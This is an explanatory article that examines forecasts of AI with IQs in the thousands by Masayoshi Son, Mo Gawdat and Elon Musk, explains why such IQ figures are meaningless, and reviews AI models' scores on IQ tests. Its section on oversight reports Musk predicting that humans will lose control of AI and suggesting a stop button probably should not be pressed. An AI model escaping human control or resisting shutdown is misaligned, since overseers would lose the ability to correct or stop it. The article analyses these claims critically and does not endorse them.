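# AI with an IQ of a thousand or a million: what the claims mean and whether people could stay in charge

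## Who says that AI will have an IQ in the thousands, and what are they claiming?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical form of AI that would far exceed people in nearly all intellectual work. Since 2017, several well-known figures in the technology industry have tried to quantify the gap. Some give an IQ, a score that ranks a person's test result against other people's, with 100 as the average. Others describe a machine thousands of times smarter than a person, or AI that exceeds the combined intelligence of all people. The size of the gap bears on whether people could still direct such a system.

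### Masayoshi Son, 2017 to 2026

Masayoshi Son founded and runs SoftBank, a Japanese technology and investment group. On 27 February 2017 he told the Mobile World Congress, the telecom industry's annual conference in Barcelona, that computers would exceed human intelligence within 30 years. Reports differ on the IQ he predicted. Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, wrote that a computer would by then have an IQ 1,000 times the average human's. Fortune's *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM’s Internet of Things Business* (2017), a Reuters dispatch from the same day, gives the figure as 10,000, compared with 100 for the average person. The Japan Times (2017), Total Telecom (2017) and Futurism also give 10,000.

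The two versions differ tenfold, since a score of 10,000 is 100 times the average and 1,000 times the average would be 100,000. Pressman's figure is probably a mistake, because Son repeated the 10,000 in Riyadh that October. *AI Will Have IQ of 10,000 in About 30 Years* (Liao, 2017) adds that Son gave 200 as the IQ of a genius.

None of these reports shows how Son arrived at the figure of 10,000. According to Total Telecom, he expected a processor to have more transistors than a human brain has neurons, which he put at 30 billion, by 2018, and 30 times as many transistors as neurons three decades later. He gave no rule for converting 30 times as many parts into 100 times the IQ. A transistor is also a poor stand-in for a neuron, because it is a simple electronic switch.

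By 2023 Son was describing future AI as a multiple of total human intelligence. In a letter in the annual report of SoftBank Group (2023), he expected AI to reach "at least 10,000 times the sum of human intelligence" within a few decades. On 4 October of that year, at the company's own conference, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI able to match people across most intellectual tasks, would arrive within ten years and have ten times the sum total of all human intelligence (CNN, 2023). Taylor (2023), in *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish*, reports that he gave 2030 as the date for the same tenfold lead.

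Son also discussed neurons in the October speech, which Kita City's *アントレプレナーの生き方（5）* (2024), a Japanese handout on the lives of entrepreneurs, quotes at length. He said that ASI would follow ten years after AGI, at 10,000 times humanity's total intelligence. He said this gap would be more like the one between a person and a goldfish than the one between a person and a monkey, since a goldfish has about one ten-thousandth of a person's neurons. At least in this speech, he used the neuron ratio to illustrate the 10,000 figure, not to derive it. He had also told the audience that the number of neurons is only the hardware side of intelligence, and that learning is the other side.

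The goldfish comparison also fits the claim badly because it sets one animal against one person, while the multiple in Son's speech was of all humanity's intelligence. If the intelligence of the world's roughly eight billion people could simply be added up, a machine that was to one person what a person is to a goldfish would fall short of Son's ASI by a factor of about eight billion.

In 2024 Son changed the baseline he used to measure AI's intelligence. In his letter of 21 June in the annual report of SoftBank Group (2024), he predicted ASI ten thousand times more intelligent than "humans" in about ten years. Eight months earlier he had predicted that AGI would be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity, but in the letter he expected it only to match a human genius. Quartz reported that at that month's shareholder meeting he put AGI at one to ten times smarter than humans. *SoftBank’s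 billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth* (Daniel, 2024) describes the ASI that Son foresaw as 10,000 times smarter than even the most intelligent person alive.

Junichi Miyakawa, who heads the group's Japanese telecom business, again compared AI with humanity as a whole that autumn. SoftBank (2024) quotes him as putting AGI at 10 times and ASI at 10,000 times the intelligence of humankind. He also said that people would soon be unable to measure intelligence with known methods, so it is unclear what the 10,000 measures.

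Son repeated the goldfish comparison in Seoul on 5 December 2025, when he met the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung. According to SpaceDaily's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025), an AFP dispatch, he said that the difference between a human brain and a goldfish's is 10,000 times and that people will become the fish. In his shareholder letter of June 2026, *CEO Message*, Son (2026) gave no multiple and wrote only that ASI will "far surpass" human intelligence.

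Over those years Son kept using the same number, but it first meant a test score, then a multiple of all humanity's intelligence, and then a multiple of one person's. The number is therefore easier to understand as a vivid way of saying "vastly" than as a forecast.

Son also has a lot of money invested in businesses that would benefit if he is right. In Barcelona he said he had paid $32 billion for the chip designer Arm because of the coming growth in computer intelligence, and he was raising a $100 billion technology fund at the time. According to SoftBank Group's annual report (2025), by June 2025 Arm made up 51% of the value of the group's holdings, and SoftBank had committed up to $32.2 billion to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Son wrote in the report that he was "going all in" on ASI. He expected a small number of companies to generate value from it equal to at least 5% of world GDP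 within ten years, and wanted SoftBank to be one of them. He makes many of his predictions to people whose money or business he wants, although that does not make the predictions false.

### Mo Gawdat, 2023

Mo Gawdat is a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's lab for experimental projects. At the Nordic Business Forum in Helsinki in September 2023, he put the IQ of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, at about 155. Brian Solis, a digital analyst who wrote up the talk, recalls that Gawdat likened this to Elon Musk's IQ. The clinical psychologist Eka Roivainen had obtained the same score from ChatGPT in March 2023, but only on the verbal part of a standard IQ test.

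Gawdat said that GPT-4 performed roughly ten times better than the version before it, and he expected similar steps to GPT-5 and GPT-6. One such step would raise an IQ of 155 to about 1,500. Solis puts this within a few years, and the business site Verdict puts it within a decade. Gawdat concluded that humans would stop innovating because, he argued, the smartest person in the room invents everything and makes all the decisions.

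Neither Solis nor Verdict gives the measure on which Gawdat found a tenfold gain, but he applied that gain to an IQ score. Working backwards by the same rule gives GPT-4's predecessor an IQ of about 15, which looks odd. A person with that score would need constant care, yet the predecessor wrote competent essays. IBTimes UK's *Is GPT-5 as Smart as Einstein?* cites a similar claim by the analyst Bill Staikos, who speculated that GPT-5 could reach an IQ-equivalent of 1,600, ten times the 160 often given for Einstein. An IQ-equivalent is a number on the human IQ scale assigned to an AI system through testing or extrapolation.

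Gawdat's interest differs from Son's. He had left Google by then, and he writes and lectures about AI, so a striking figure helps him hold an audience. He used this one to urge business leaders to petition their governments for cooperation on AI policy. Beatriz Valle, an analyst Verdict asked about the talk, agreed that current AI's capabilities were staggering but wondered why Gawdat had chosen 2037 as his cutoff date for AGI.

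### Elon Musk, 2026

Musk did not use IQ when he discussed AI with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, in an interview dated 23 July 2026. He guessed that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years (transcript, *Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). When Beddoes asked whether humans would be in control in ten years' time, he thought it unlikely and compared people's position to that of chimpanzees. Musk hedged both statements, but the interview's title is a flat claim that humans will no longer be in control in ten years.

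Musk had earlier warned that AI could be "vastly smarter" than any human as early as 2025, as Taylor noted in October 2023, but no 2025 system clearly met that description. That is a reason to treat his newer dates with caution, though it does not refute the underlying prediction.

His business interests could influence his claims in more than one way. He helped to create OpenAI, fell out with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and launched his own AI company in 2023, so he competes with the firms whose progress he describes. He also told Beddoes that he could see no way to stop AI and that one could either be sad about it or join in, a view that suits an AI developer whether or not it is correct.

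### A score, a multiple and a total

These men are making three different kinds of claim, and reporters often turn one into another.

An IQ score places a person's test result relative to a norm sample, the group whose results fix what each score means. Test makers set the average at 100 and usually count 15 points to a standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread around the average. Someone with an IQ of 115 is thus one standard deviation above average. Son's 2017 figure of 10,000 and Gawdat's figure of 1,500 are claims of this kind, so they are subject to whatever limits the scale has when nobody in the norm sample comes near such a result.

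"Ten thousand times smarter" is a multiple, so it needs a baseline and a scale with a true zero, such as length or weight. Son's baseline has ranged from people in general to the whole of humanity, and IQ has no true zero. IBTimes UK's *SoftBank wants to kick-start 'singularity', create AI with IQ of 10,000* converts Son's IQ of 10,000 into AI that surpasses human intelligence "by over 100 times", apparently by dividing by the average score of 100. Multiplying by 100 instead turns Son's "10,000 times smarter" into an IQ of one million, but that conversion is equally unsound, and the figure appears in none of the statements by Son, Gawdat or Musk described above.

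Musk's claim is that AI will exceed the combined intelligence of all humans. He did not say how to add one person's intelligence to another's, so the claim cannot be checked as stated. It could also come true without any single machine being smarter than a clever person, since enough copies of a human-level system, running day and night, might together exceed the human total. The claim therefore leaves open which of two different problems people would face: directing a vast workforce of ordinary ability, or directing one mind whose reasoning nobody can follow.

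Confusing these claims can lead to contradiction. Verdict's article states that an IQ of 1,500 would count as AGI, then defines AGI as intelligence equal to that of humans, whose average score is 100.

### Superintelligence, alignment, oversight and being in charge

Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly all intellectual work. SoftBank (2023) extends the definition to every task and problem, and adds that such a system is said to learn and evolve on its own. Neither definition includes a number for how much more capable the system must be. A system could qualify by outperforming the best people in field after field, and its developers might still have no way to tell whether it was ten times or ten thousand times more capable.

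Alignment is the degree to which a system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend. It is separate from capability, so a very capable system may still pursue something its developers never wanted. Son has tended to treat the two as linked. In his 2025 letter he granted that AI without empathy or care could pose significant risks, but wrote that he did not believe AI to be "that foolish", as though good conduct came with intelligence. That is an assumption about alignment, and a high IQ score or a large multiple of human intelligence is not evidence for it.

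Oversight means that people, or tools they trust, check what an AI system does and correct it. Alignment, by contrast, is a property of the system itself. A company exercises oversight when its programmers review AI-written code before anyone runs it, whatever the system's aims. The less the programmers can check, the more the company depends on the system's alignment.

People are in charge of an AI system if they can set its aims, judge and veto what it does, and stop or replace it. They can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, an investor may choose a fund manager's goal and keep the right to dismiss her without being able to tell a good trade from a bad one.

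Son and Musk address different parts of this. Son's 2026 message describes AI agents that work to advance "the goals we give them", so people would still set the aims. In his 2023 letter, however, he expected AI to surpass the limits of human comprehension, and people who cannot understand a plan have poor grounds for vetoing it. Musk told Beddoes that even if there were a stop button, people probably should not press it, which leaves open whether they would be able to stop AI. When he called human control unlikely, he did not say which of these abilities he expected people to lose. His prediction could prove partly right if people could no longer judge what AI systems do but could still switch them off.

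## Does an IQ of 1,000 or a million mean anything?

Psychologists have calculated IQ in two ways, and neither gives a score of 1,000 the meaning that Son or Gawdat needed. The older method compared a child's performance with that of older and younger children. The current one compares a person with others of about the same age, so the number of people available for comparison limits how high a score can go.

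### The ratio score

In 1905 the French researchers Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a test for identifying schoolchildren with intellectual disabilities. A child who passed the tasks that six-year-olds usually pass, and nothing harder, had a mental age of six. The German psychologist William Stern later proposed dividing mental age by actual age. With the result multiplied by 100, the formula became:

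IQ = (mental age ÷ actual age) × 100

*Standardization and the Intelligence Quotient*, a chapter in an open textbook, gives the example of an eight-year-old who does as well as the average ten-year-old and therefore scores 125.

The formula fails for adults because average performance levels off around the end of the teens, while age keeps rising. A 40-year-old who did as well as the average 20-year-old would score 50, despite being about average for their age.

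Dividing mental age by actual age and multiplying by 100 can produce very large scores, but only for the very young. A two-year-old who performed like an average 20-year-old would score 1,000. A chatbot that had existed for one year and performed at the same level would score 2,000, though nothing in its answers would be superhuman. A score of one million would require a mental age 10,000 times the actual age. For a one-year-old, that is a mental age of 10,000 years, which is undefined because a mental age is set by the average performance of people that old, and no one has lived that long.

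Some forecasts about AI still use mental age. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, cites an essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. That comparison has the same limit as the ratio score, since there are no school grades above the adult level.

### The deviation score

Modern tests use a deviation score:

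IQ = 100 + 15z

Here z is the distance between a person's result and the norm sample's average, counted in standard deviations.

Canivez (2010), in *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale—Fourth Edition*, describes how the publisher of the WAIS-IV, a widely used adult test, produced its scores. The norm sample was 2,200 people aged 16 to 90, whose sex, ethnicity, education and region roughly matched the US census. The publisher divided them into 13 age groups. Within each group, it converted the raw result on every subtest, such as vocabulary or arithmetic, into a scaled score with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. It added up the scaled scores on ten core subtests and fitted the totals to a normal distribution, or bell curve, to get IQ scores.

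Because of that last step, an IQ score is essentially a rank. A person who outperforms about 97.7% of their age group gets z = 2 and an IQ of 130, however many more questions they answered than the person just below them. Test makers also choose the bell shape, so it is not evidence that intelligence naturally follows a bell curve.

The same answers can earn different IQs depending on the comparison group. A 75-year-old and a 25-year-old with identical raw results will usually receive different IQs, because the test compares each of them with people their own age. The date of the norm sample also matters, because raw results in many countries rose by about three IQ points a decade during the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), though the rise has since slowed or reversed in some places. Publishers therefore collect new norms from time to time. According to Pearson's *WAIS-5 “By the numbers”*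 (2025), the norm sample for the current edition of the WAIS consists of 2,020 people tested in 2023 and 2024. Anyone who predicts that a machine will have an IQ of 10,000 decades from now would have to say which norm sample and age group it is being compared with.

### How rare such scores would be

On a normal distribution, every score corresponds to a frequency. The table gives the share of people who would reach or exceed each score.

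| IQ | z | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 | about 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | about 1 in 44 |
| 160 | 4 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 195 | 6.33 | about 1 in 8 billion |
| 1,000 | 60 | about 1 in 10 to the power 784 |
| 10,000 | 660 | about 1 in 10 to the power 94,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 66,660 | about 1 in 10 to the power 965 million |

Among the roughly 8 billion people alive, the highest IQ would be about 195. Ten times as many people would raise it by only about five points, and the next tenfold increase by slightly less. Among 100 billion people, roughly the number who have ever lived, the highest would be about 201.

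The frequencies collapse so quickly because they depend on the square of z. For large z, the share of people above a score is close to

e^(−z²/2) ÷ (z × √(2π))

For an IQ of 1,000, z is 60 and z²/2 is 1,800, so the numerator is about 1 in 10 to the power 782. Dividing by 60 × √(2π), which is about 150, gives 1 in 10 to the power 784. For comparison, the observable universe has roughly 10 to the power 80 atoms.

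These figures show that an IQ of 1,000, if it meant what other IQ scores mean, would be a rank of first among more people than could ever exist. They do not estimate how likely such a person is to be born, because nobody knows whether human ability follows a bell curve that far out. A machine would not be drawn from the human population anyway.

### Where real tests stop

The highest scorers in norm samples fall far below 195. A sample of 2,200 has only about a 7% chance of including even one person at 160 or above. Each of the 13 age groups in the WAIS-IV sample had about 170 people on average, and the highest scorer in a group that size would typically be near 138. The publisher filled in the upper part of the scale by fitting curves across the age groups and smoothing out irregularities, so the highest scores rest partly on extrapolation.

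Canivez gives the range of the WAIS-IV as 40 to 160, which he considers wide enough for most clinical purposes. A person or machine that answered every question correctly would score 160 at most.

Some people already hit this ceiling. Examiners normally stop a subtest after a set number of failures, but according to Pearson, intellectually gifted people often reach that point late or never. Those who never reach it run out of questions, so the examiner cannot tell how much further they could have gone.

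Test publishers can extend the IQ scale a little. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) provides additional scores for the Wechsler test for children. The publisher developed them after requests from a US association for gifted children. Similar norms for the previous edition went up to 210. On a bell curve, only about one child in 9 trillion would score 210, so a score that high can't show how rare a child is, as IQ scores usually do. It is still useful for distinguishing between children who would otherwise share the same top score.

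Adding AI systems to the norm sample would not solve this problem. An IQ of 100 would then be the average of a mixed group of people and machines, and a system far beyond any human might score only 115 if the sample included many similar systems. Harder questions alone would not be enough either. If no person can answer a question, test makers can't tell from the norm sample whether it is slightly or vastly too hard for people.

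On tasks with a physical unit, z can be a plain distance from the average instead of a rank. Suppose people do an average of 10 sums a minute, with a standard deviation of 3, and a computer does a billion. Its z would be about 330 million, which the formula turns into an "IQ" of 5 billion. The arithmetic is sound, but the machine may be unable to do anything except add. Most intellectual work also has no unit like sums per minute, so we can't measure a distance of 60 standard deviations in it.

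### Why nobody is "twice as intelligent" on this scale

IQ is not a ratio scale, since it has no true zero, and test makers chose both the 100 and the 15.

The ratio between two people's scores on the Wechsler test depends on that choice. On the IQ scale, a person two standard deviations above the average scores 130 and a person two below it scores 70. On the scale that the publisher uses for subtests, the same two positions are 16 and 4. If ratios of scores meant anything, the first person would be 1.9 times as intelligent as the second on one scale and four times as intelligent on the other.

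Even equal steps on the IQ scale may not represent equal increases in ability. About 34% of people score between 100 and 115, and about 0.13% between 145 and 160. Both ranges span 15 points, but no one has shown that the difference in ability is the same. Brock similarly criticizes Sam Altman for writing of "linearly increasing intelligence", a phrase that makes sense only if equal steps represent equal increases in intelligence.

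An ordinal scale only ranks things. Brock compares IQ with a well-known ordinal scale, the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which of them scratches which. Topaz is at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum. Similarly, a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. One could add that a Mohs hardness of 1,000 would be as meaningless as an IQ of 1,000, because it would require 990 more minerals, each able to scratch the one before.

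Mineralogists, however, can also measure hardness with instruments that apply a known force. That is how they know that diamond is four times as hard as corundum, which the Mohs ranking doesn't show. Intelligence might likewise be a real quantity that IQ measures only crudely, and a better measure might some day give "twice as intelligent" a meaning.

### Michell's argument

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell thinks psychology has never shown this. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), he defines measurement as finding the ratio of an amount of an attribute to a unit of that attribute. For example, a table is two metres long if it is twice as long as a metre rule.

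Such ratios exist only if the attribute has a particular structure. Michell lists five conditions, based on work that the mathematician Otto Hölder published in 1901:

- Any two amounts are either equal or differ by a third amount of the same kind.
- Two amounts add up to the same total in either order.
- When three amounts are added, the grouping makes no difference.
- Between any two different amounts there is always another.
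- The series of amounts has no gaps.

Hölder proved that if all of this holds, then for any two amounts *a* and *b* there is a number *r* such that *a* = *r* × *b*. "Ten times as much" then has a definite meaning, which it may lack without that structure.

For length, anyone can check some of the conditions by laying two rigid rods end to end, finding a third that exactly spans them, then swapping the first two and seeing whether the third still fits. Michell points out that the evidence that temperature and density are quantities is entirely indirect, so he isn't demanding that psychologists test mental attributes this directly. He argues that "this attribute is a quantity" is a hypothesis that could be false, and that scientists should test it before they build instruments to measure the attribute.

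Michell argues that psychologists built instruments to measure abilities without first testing whether abilities have additive structure. Charles Spearman, the British psychologist who founded the study of general intelligence, treated abilities as quantities. He tested his theory about how many abilities a task draws on, but the results would have been the same whether or not those abilities had additive structure. In 1946 the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to a rule. Michell looked up the definition in 44 psychology books from the 1950s to the 1990s and found that 39 used some version of Stevens's, and none came close to the one used in physics. Shalizi notes in *Measurement in Psychology*, his review of Michell's book of that name, that under Stevens's definition social security numbers are measurements of people.

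In 1964 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published the theory of conjoint measurement, which provides tests for additive structure using only comparisons of more and less. Suppose that success on a puzzle depends on the solver's ability plus the easiness of the puzzle. Ann does at least as well on puzzle Y as Ben does on puzzle X, and Ben does at least as well on puzzle Z as Cat does on puzzle Y. If ability and easiness really add, Ann must do at least as well on Z as Cat does on X. If real results violated this, the additive theory would be wrong. Michell says the theory inspired relatively few experiments and that most psychologists working with numbers ignored it. He repeated the charge in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (Michell, 2008), where he complained that measurement theory was missing from the usual training of test specialists.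 He was still criticising Stevens in *Representational measurement theory* (Michell, 2020).

Some test specialists answer that in physics as well as psychology, scientists can test a hypothesis such as "intelligence is a quantity" only together with the rest of a theory. That is a fair point against the harsher parts of Michell's case, where he calls the field's attitude a "thought disorder", but it does not supply the missing evidence. Although Michell has not shown that intelligence is not a quantity, anyone who says that AI will be 10,000 times smarter than people is assuming that it is one, which nobody has established. Son's "sum of human intelligence" relies on this assumption even more directly, because it adds one person's intelligence to another's.

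### What g, prediction and item-response models can rescue

There is good evidence that IQ scores are more than arbitrary numbers. In 1904, Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He explained this by a general factor, now called *g*, alongside abilities specific to each task. The pattern has held up, and Canivez reports that every subtest of the WAIS-IV intelligence test correlates positively with every other. Among people, a good result in arithmetic carries some information about vocabulary, so a single score can summarise a lot.

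However, *g* has no zero point or unit that could give meaning to an IQ of 1,000. Researchers extract it from correlations between test scores, which stay the same if everyone's scores rise by 50 points or double. Everyone could therefore become much more capable without any change in *g*. *g* also describes how people differ from each other, and machines need not share that pattern. A pocket calculator, for example, is excellent at arithmetic but cannot define a word.

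IQ scores also predict school achievement. Canivez cites a study of 93 high-school students in which WAIS-IV scores correlated between 0.65 and 0.88 with overall results in different areas of a school achievement test. Squaring those correlations shows that IQ scores statistically account for roughly 42% to 77% of the differences in achievement. The link is strong, though the sample was small and school achievement is the outcome one would most expect an IQ test to predict.

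IQ scores predict so well that they probably reflect something real. Michell accepts that a test can be useful for prediction, but argues that its success still has to be explained. A ranking can predict very well without measuring an amount, just as the Mohs scale predicts which mineral will scratch which. The evidence that IQ predicts achievement also comes from people within the normal range. If the same relationship held far beyond that range, with a correlation of 0.8, an IQ of 1,000 would predict an achievement score 48 standard deviations above average. No achievement test has scores that high, so the predicted score would be as undefined as the IQ.

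Item-response models offer more. They place people and test questions on one line, so that a person's position depends on which questions they can answer and not only on whom they outperform. In the simplest version, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, a person with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. One extra unit of ability raises it to 73%, and three extra units raise it to 95%. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of success on every question in the set by about 2.7.

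*Scientific Measurement*, an essay defending Rasch's approach, replies to Michell that the model tests whether a single variable dominates people's answers, whereas simply adding up ratings assumes that one does. This is a real test because answers can fail to fit the model. It differs slightly from the test Michell wanted, because a variable could dominate without being an amount. But success rates that followed the formula exactly would also pass the check with Ann, Ben and Cat, so a close fit is evidence for additive structure.

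The Rasch model can express the gap between two test-takers' abilities as odds, but it does not make one ability score (θ) twice another. Adding 10 to every person's ability and every question's difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, but turns abilities of 1 and 2 into 11 and 12. We can still define "twice as able" as having twice the odds of success. A system 10,000 times as able as an average person would then solve 99.99% of the problems that the person solves half the time. If we assume for simplicity that one standard deviation of human ability equals one unit on the Rasch scale, the gap of 9.2 units corresponds to an IQ of about 238, far below 10,000 or a million.

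The model also has a ceiling. If someone answers every question correctly, the standard method of estimation gives no finite ability, because a higher value of θ always fits the answers better. On the same simplified assumption, a system with an IQ of 1,000 would have a 50% chance of answering questions that an average person would get right about once in 10²⁶ attempts. Nobody could measure the difficulty of such questions by giving them to people. Testing a chain of solvers, each somewhat better than the last, might link the two levels, but it would produce a new scale with its own unit, not an extension of IQ. The order of difficulty would also have to be similar for people and machines to place both on the same scale.

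### Is there a single thing to be ahead in?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He writes that people imagine intelligence as something like loudness, so they can easily picture it rising past the human level. Kelly suggests trying to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. There is no accepted order. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is far behind people in other respects.

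He also argues that a mind cannot be best at everything, because engineers have to make trade-offs, so a general-purpose system will lose to specialised ones at their own jobs. He expects machines as a group to exceed people in many dimensions, but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better." He compares this with physical work, where after 200 years of industry no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does.

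Kelly is right about the number, because if there are many kinds of ability and no agreed way to combine them, there is no fact about whether a machine is 10 or 10,000 times smarter than a person. Suppose a system solves 90 of 100 mathematical problems where a person solves 30, and completes 60 of 100 writing tasks where the person completes 50. The system is three times as good at the mathematics and 1.2 times as good at the writing, so its overall multiple can be anything from 1.2 to 3, depending on how much weight each set gets. On harder mathematical problems, the person might solve only 3 while the system still solved 90, which would raise the top of that range to 30.

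But in that example the system comes out ahead under every choice of weights, because it is better at both kinds of task. "Smarter than humans" can therefore have a clear meaning even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. If a system is better at nearly everything, the ranking changes only when the few exceptions are given a great deal of weight. The size of the lead remains undefined.

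Kelly would probably answer that trade-offs prevent any one system from getting that far. Trade-offs do limit what a designer can achieve with a given amount of hardware and energy, but a machine can be larger than a brain and use more power. A general system could also lose to a dedicated chess program at chess and to a calculator at arithmetic, and still be better than any person at both. It could use those specialised tools itself. Kelly was writing in 2017, when most AI systems did one narrow job each. By 2023 GPT-4 alone could write essays, translate and produce computer code. This does not refute his prediction, but it makes the comparison with industrial machines less persuasive.

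Kelly also argues that if the best physicists became 1,000 times smarter, they would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider, because experiments take equipment and time. So even if "1,000 times smarter" had a clear meaning, it would not bring 1,000 times as much progress or power.

Without the IQ figure, the remaining claim is that a single AI system could outperform any person at nearly all intellectual work, which is the definition of superintelligence. People can check this one task at a time, by comparing results on proofs, programs or business plans, and find where the claim fails.

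## What happens when AI systems take IQ tests?

No IQ test can produce a score of 1,000, but researchers give AI models tests written for people, and most of the results fall within the human range. *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (2015) describes an early attempt with the verbal part of a Wechsler test for young children, which includes questions such as why people shake hands. In 2023, Roivainen reported a verbal score of 155 for ChatGPT. A psychologist dismissed that score in *Debunking LLM "IQ Test" Results* (2023), arguing that the assumptions IQ questions make about people's working memory and earlier exposure to the questions do not hold for a language model.

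### Tracking AI

Many of the AI IQ scores in the press come from Maxim Lott's website Tracking AI, which gives models two tests. The public one, Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, has 35 visual puzzles worth one point each and a 25-minute time limit. In its worked example, eight boxes of a grid contain shapes and the test-taker chooses the ninth from six options. Scores run only from 85 to 145. Lott keeps the other test offline so that its questions stay out of models' training data, as The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* explains.

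Bug's Croatian report *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) describes how Tracking AI tests models. Models that can process images receive the original puzzles, and the others receive a description in words. If a model refuses to answer, Tracking AI may ask up to ten times and counts the latest answer. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, the score is an average of the last seven runs and is published without a margin of error.

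The number of correct answers determines the IQ. In *AIs ranked by IQ*, a post about tests from March 2024, 13 correct answers out of 35 gave an IQ of 85, and each question near that level was worth 3 points. The post used the same rate to estimate scores below 85, which Mensa Norway does not report. At that rate, someone who guessed on every question would get about 6 right and score about 64. According to Voronoi's *The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026), the image version of GPT-4o scored 63 in 2025, so it may have done no better than guessing.

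In the 2025 results that Voronoi lists, OpenAI's o3 had the top public score at 135. In April 2026, Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and the image version of GPT-5.4 Pro shared the lead with 145. On the unpublished test, GPT-5.6 reached 136 in July 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 130, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). On a bell curve, about 99% of people score below 136.

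### Very high and very low scores on the same battery

Mensa's puzzles test one kind of reasoning, while the Wechsler battery (WAIS-IV) covers several abilities. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) explains how researchers adapted the battery for AI models. They turned each question into a separate prompt and gave the picture tasks only to models that could process images. One of two clinical psychologists trained on the test then scored the answers.

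*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers, who work at Google and the University of Washington, left out the subtests that require using a hand, such as arranging blocks, so they had no score for processing speed.

The models scored between 114 and 145 on verbal comprehension and between 139 and 150 on working memory. They scored between 50 and 81 on perceptual reasoning, which includes completing patterns and spotting what is missing from a picture. GPT-4 Turbo scored 150 on working memory and 50 on perceptual reasoning, a gap of more than six standard deviations.

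A single total would hide this. GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the 11 subtests add up to 128, on a scale where the average person gets 10 per subtest. A person who scored 12 on each verbal and memory subtest and 11 on each perceptual one would get the same total.

| Subtests | GPT-4 Turbo | Imagined person |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension (4) | 66 | 48 |
| Working memory (3) | 57 | 36 |
| Perceptual reasoning (4) | 5 | 44 |
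| Total | 128 | 128 |

The person is slightly above average at everything, while GPT-4 Turbo is in the top 10% on seven subtests and the bottom 1% on the other four. An employer who knew only their totals would have no reason to prefer one over the other, even though the model would probably be good at proofreading and hopeless at reading wiring diagrams.

Newer models' scores are less uneven across skills. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also wrote a benchmark of 428 new questions, modelled on the Wechsler subtests but including much harder ones. On its pattern puzzles, Google's models improved from 29% correct with Gemini 1.5 Flash to 80% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers' table also shows accuracy at finding what is missing from a picture rising from 53% to 80%, although they describe the visual skill involved, making sense of the parts of a scene, as "largely stagnant". Gemini 3.1 Pro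 still did worse on those two tasks than on the verbal and memory tasks, where it scored 97% or more.

### Why a model's score can mislead

Mensa Norway's puzzles are public on its website, and developers train models on huge amounts of text and images from the web, so a model might recall an answer that a person would have to work out. In the week OpenAI released o3, the model scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the unpublished one, CryptoSlate reported. Training data could explain the 20-point gap, but so could a harder unpublished test. If people who had seen neither test did equally well on both, training data would be the likelier cause.

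GPT-5.6's score of 136 on the unpublished test is harder to dismiss in this way. But keeping a test offline only keeps its own questions out of the training data. A model may still have trained on thousands of similar puzzles, while most people who take an IQ test have seen few.

Converting pictures to words creates a different problem, because the person who writes the description solves part of the puzzle. Suppose each row of a grid contains one repeated shape. If the description reads "third row: circle, circle, empty", the model no longer has to work out which features of the picture matter. But a long description of a complicated figure could make an easy puzzle harder. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?*, a Turkish article, lists the public scores from April 2026 and includes several models twice.

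| Model | Puzzles in words | Puzzles as pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 130 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

Claude Opus 4.6 did 48 points worse with pictures, and GPT-5.4 Pro did 72 points better. GPT-5.4 Pro's lower score, 73, was probably caused by the format rather than by poor reasoning. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports that the model with this score got 130 on the unpublished test, although it calls the model GPT-5.5 Pro. The format may matter less as models improve. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues set the same kind of algebra problem in words and in pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62% of the written problems and 28% of the pictured ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97% of both.

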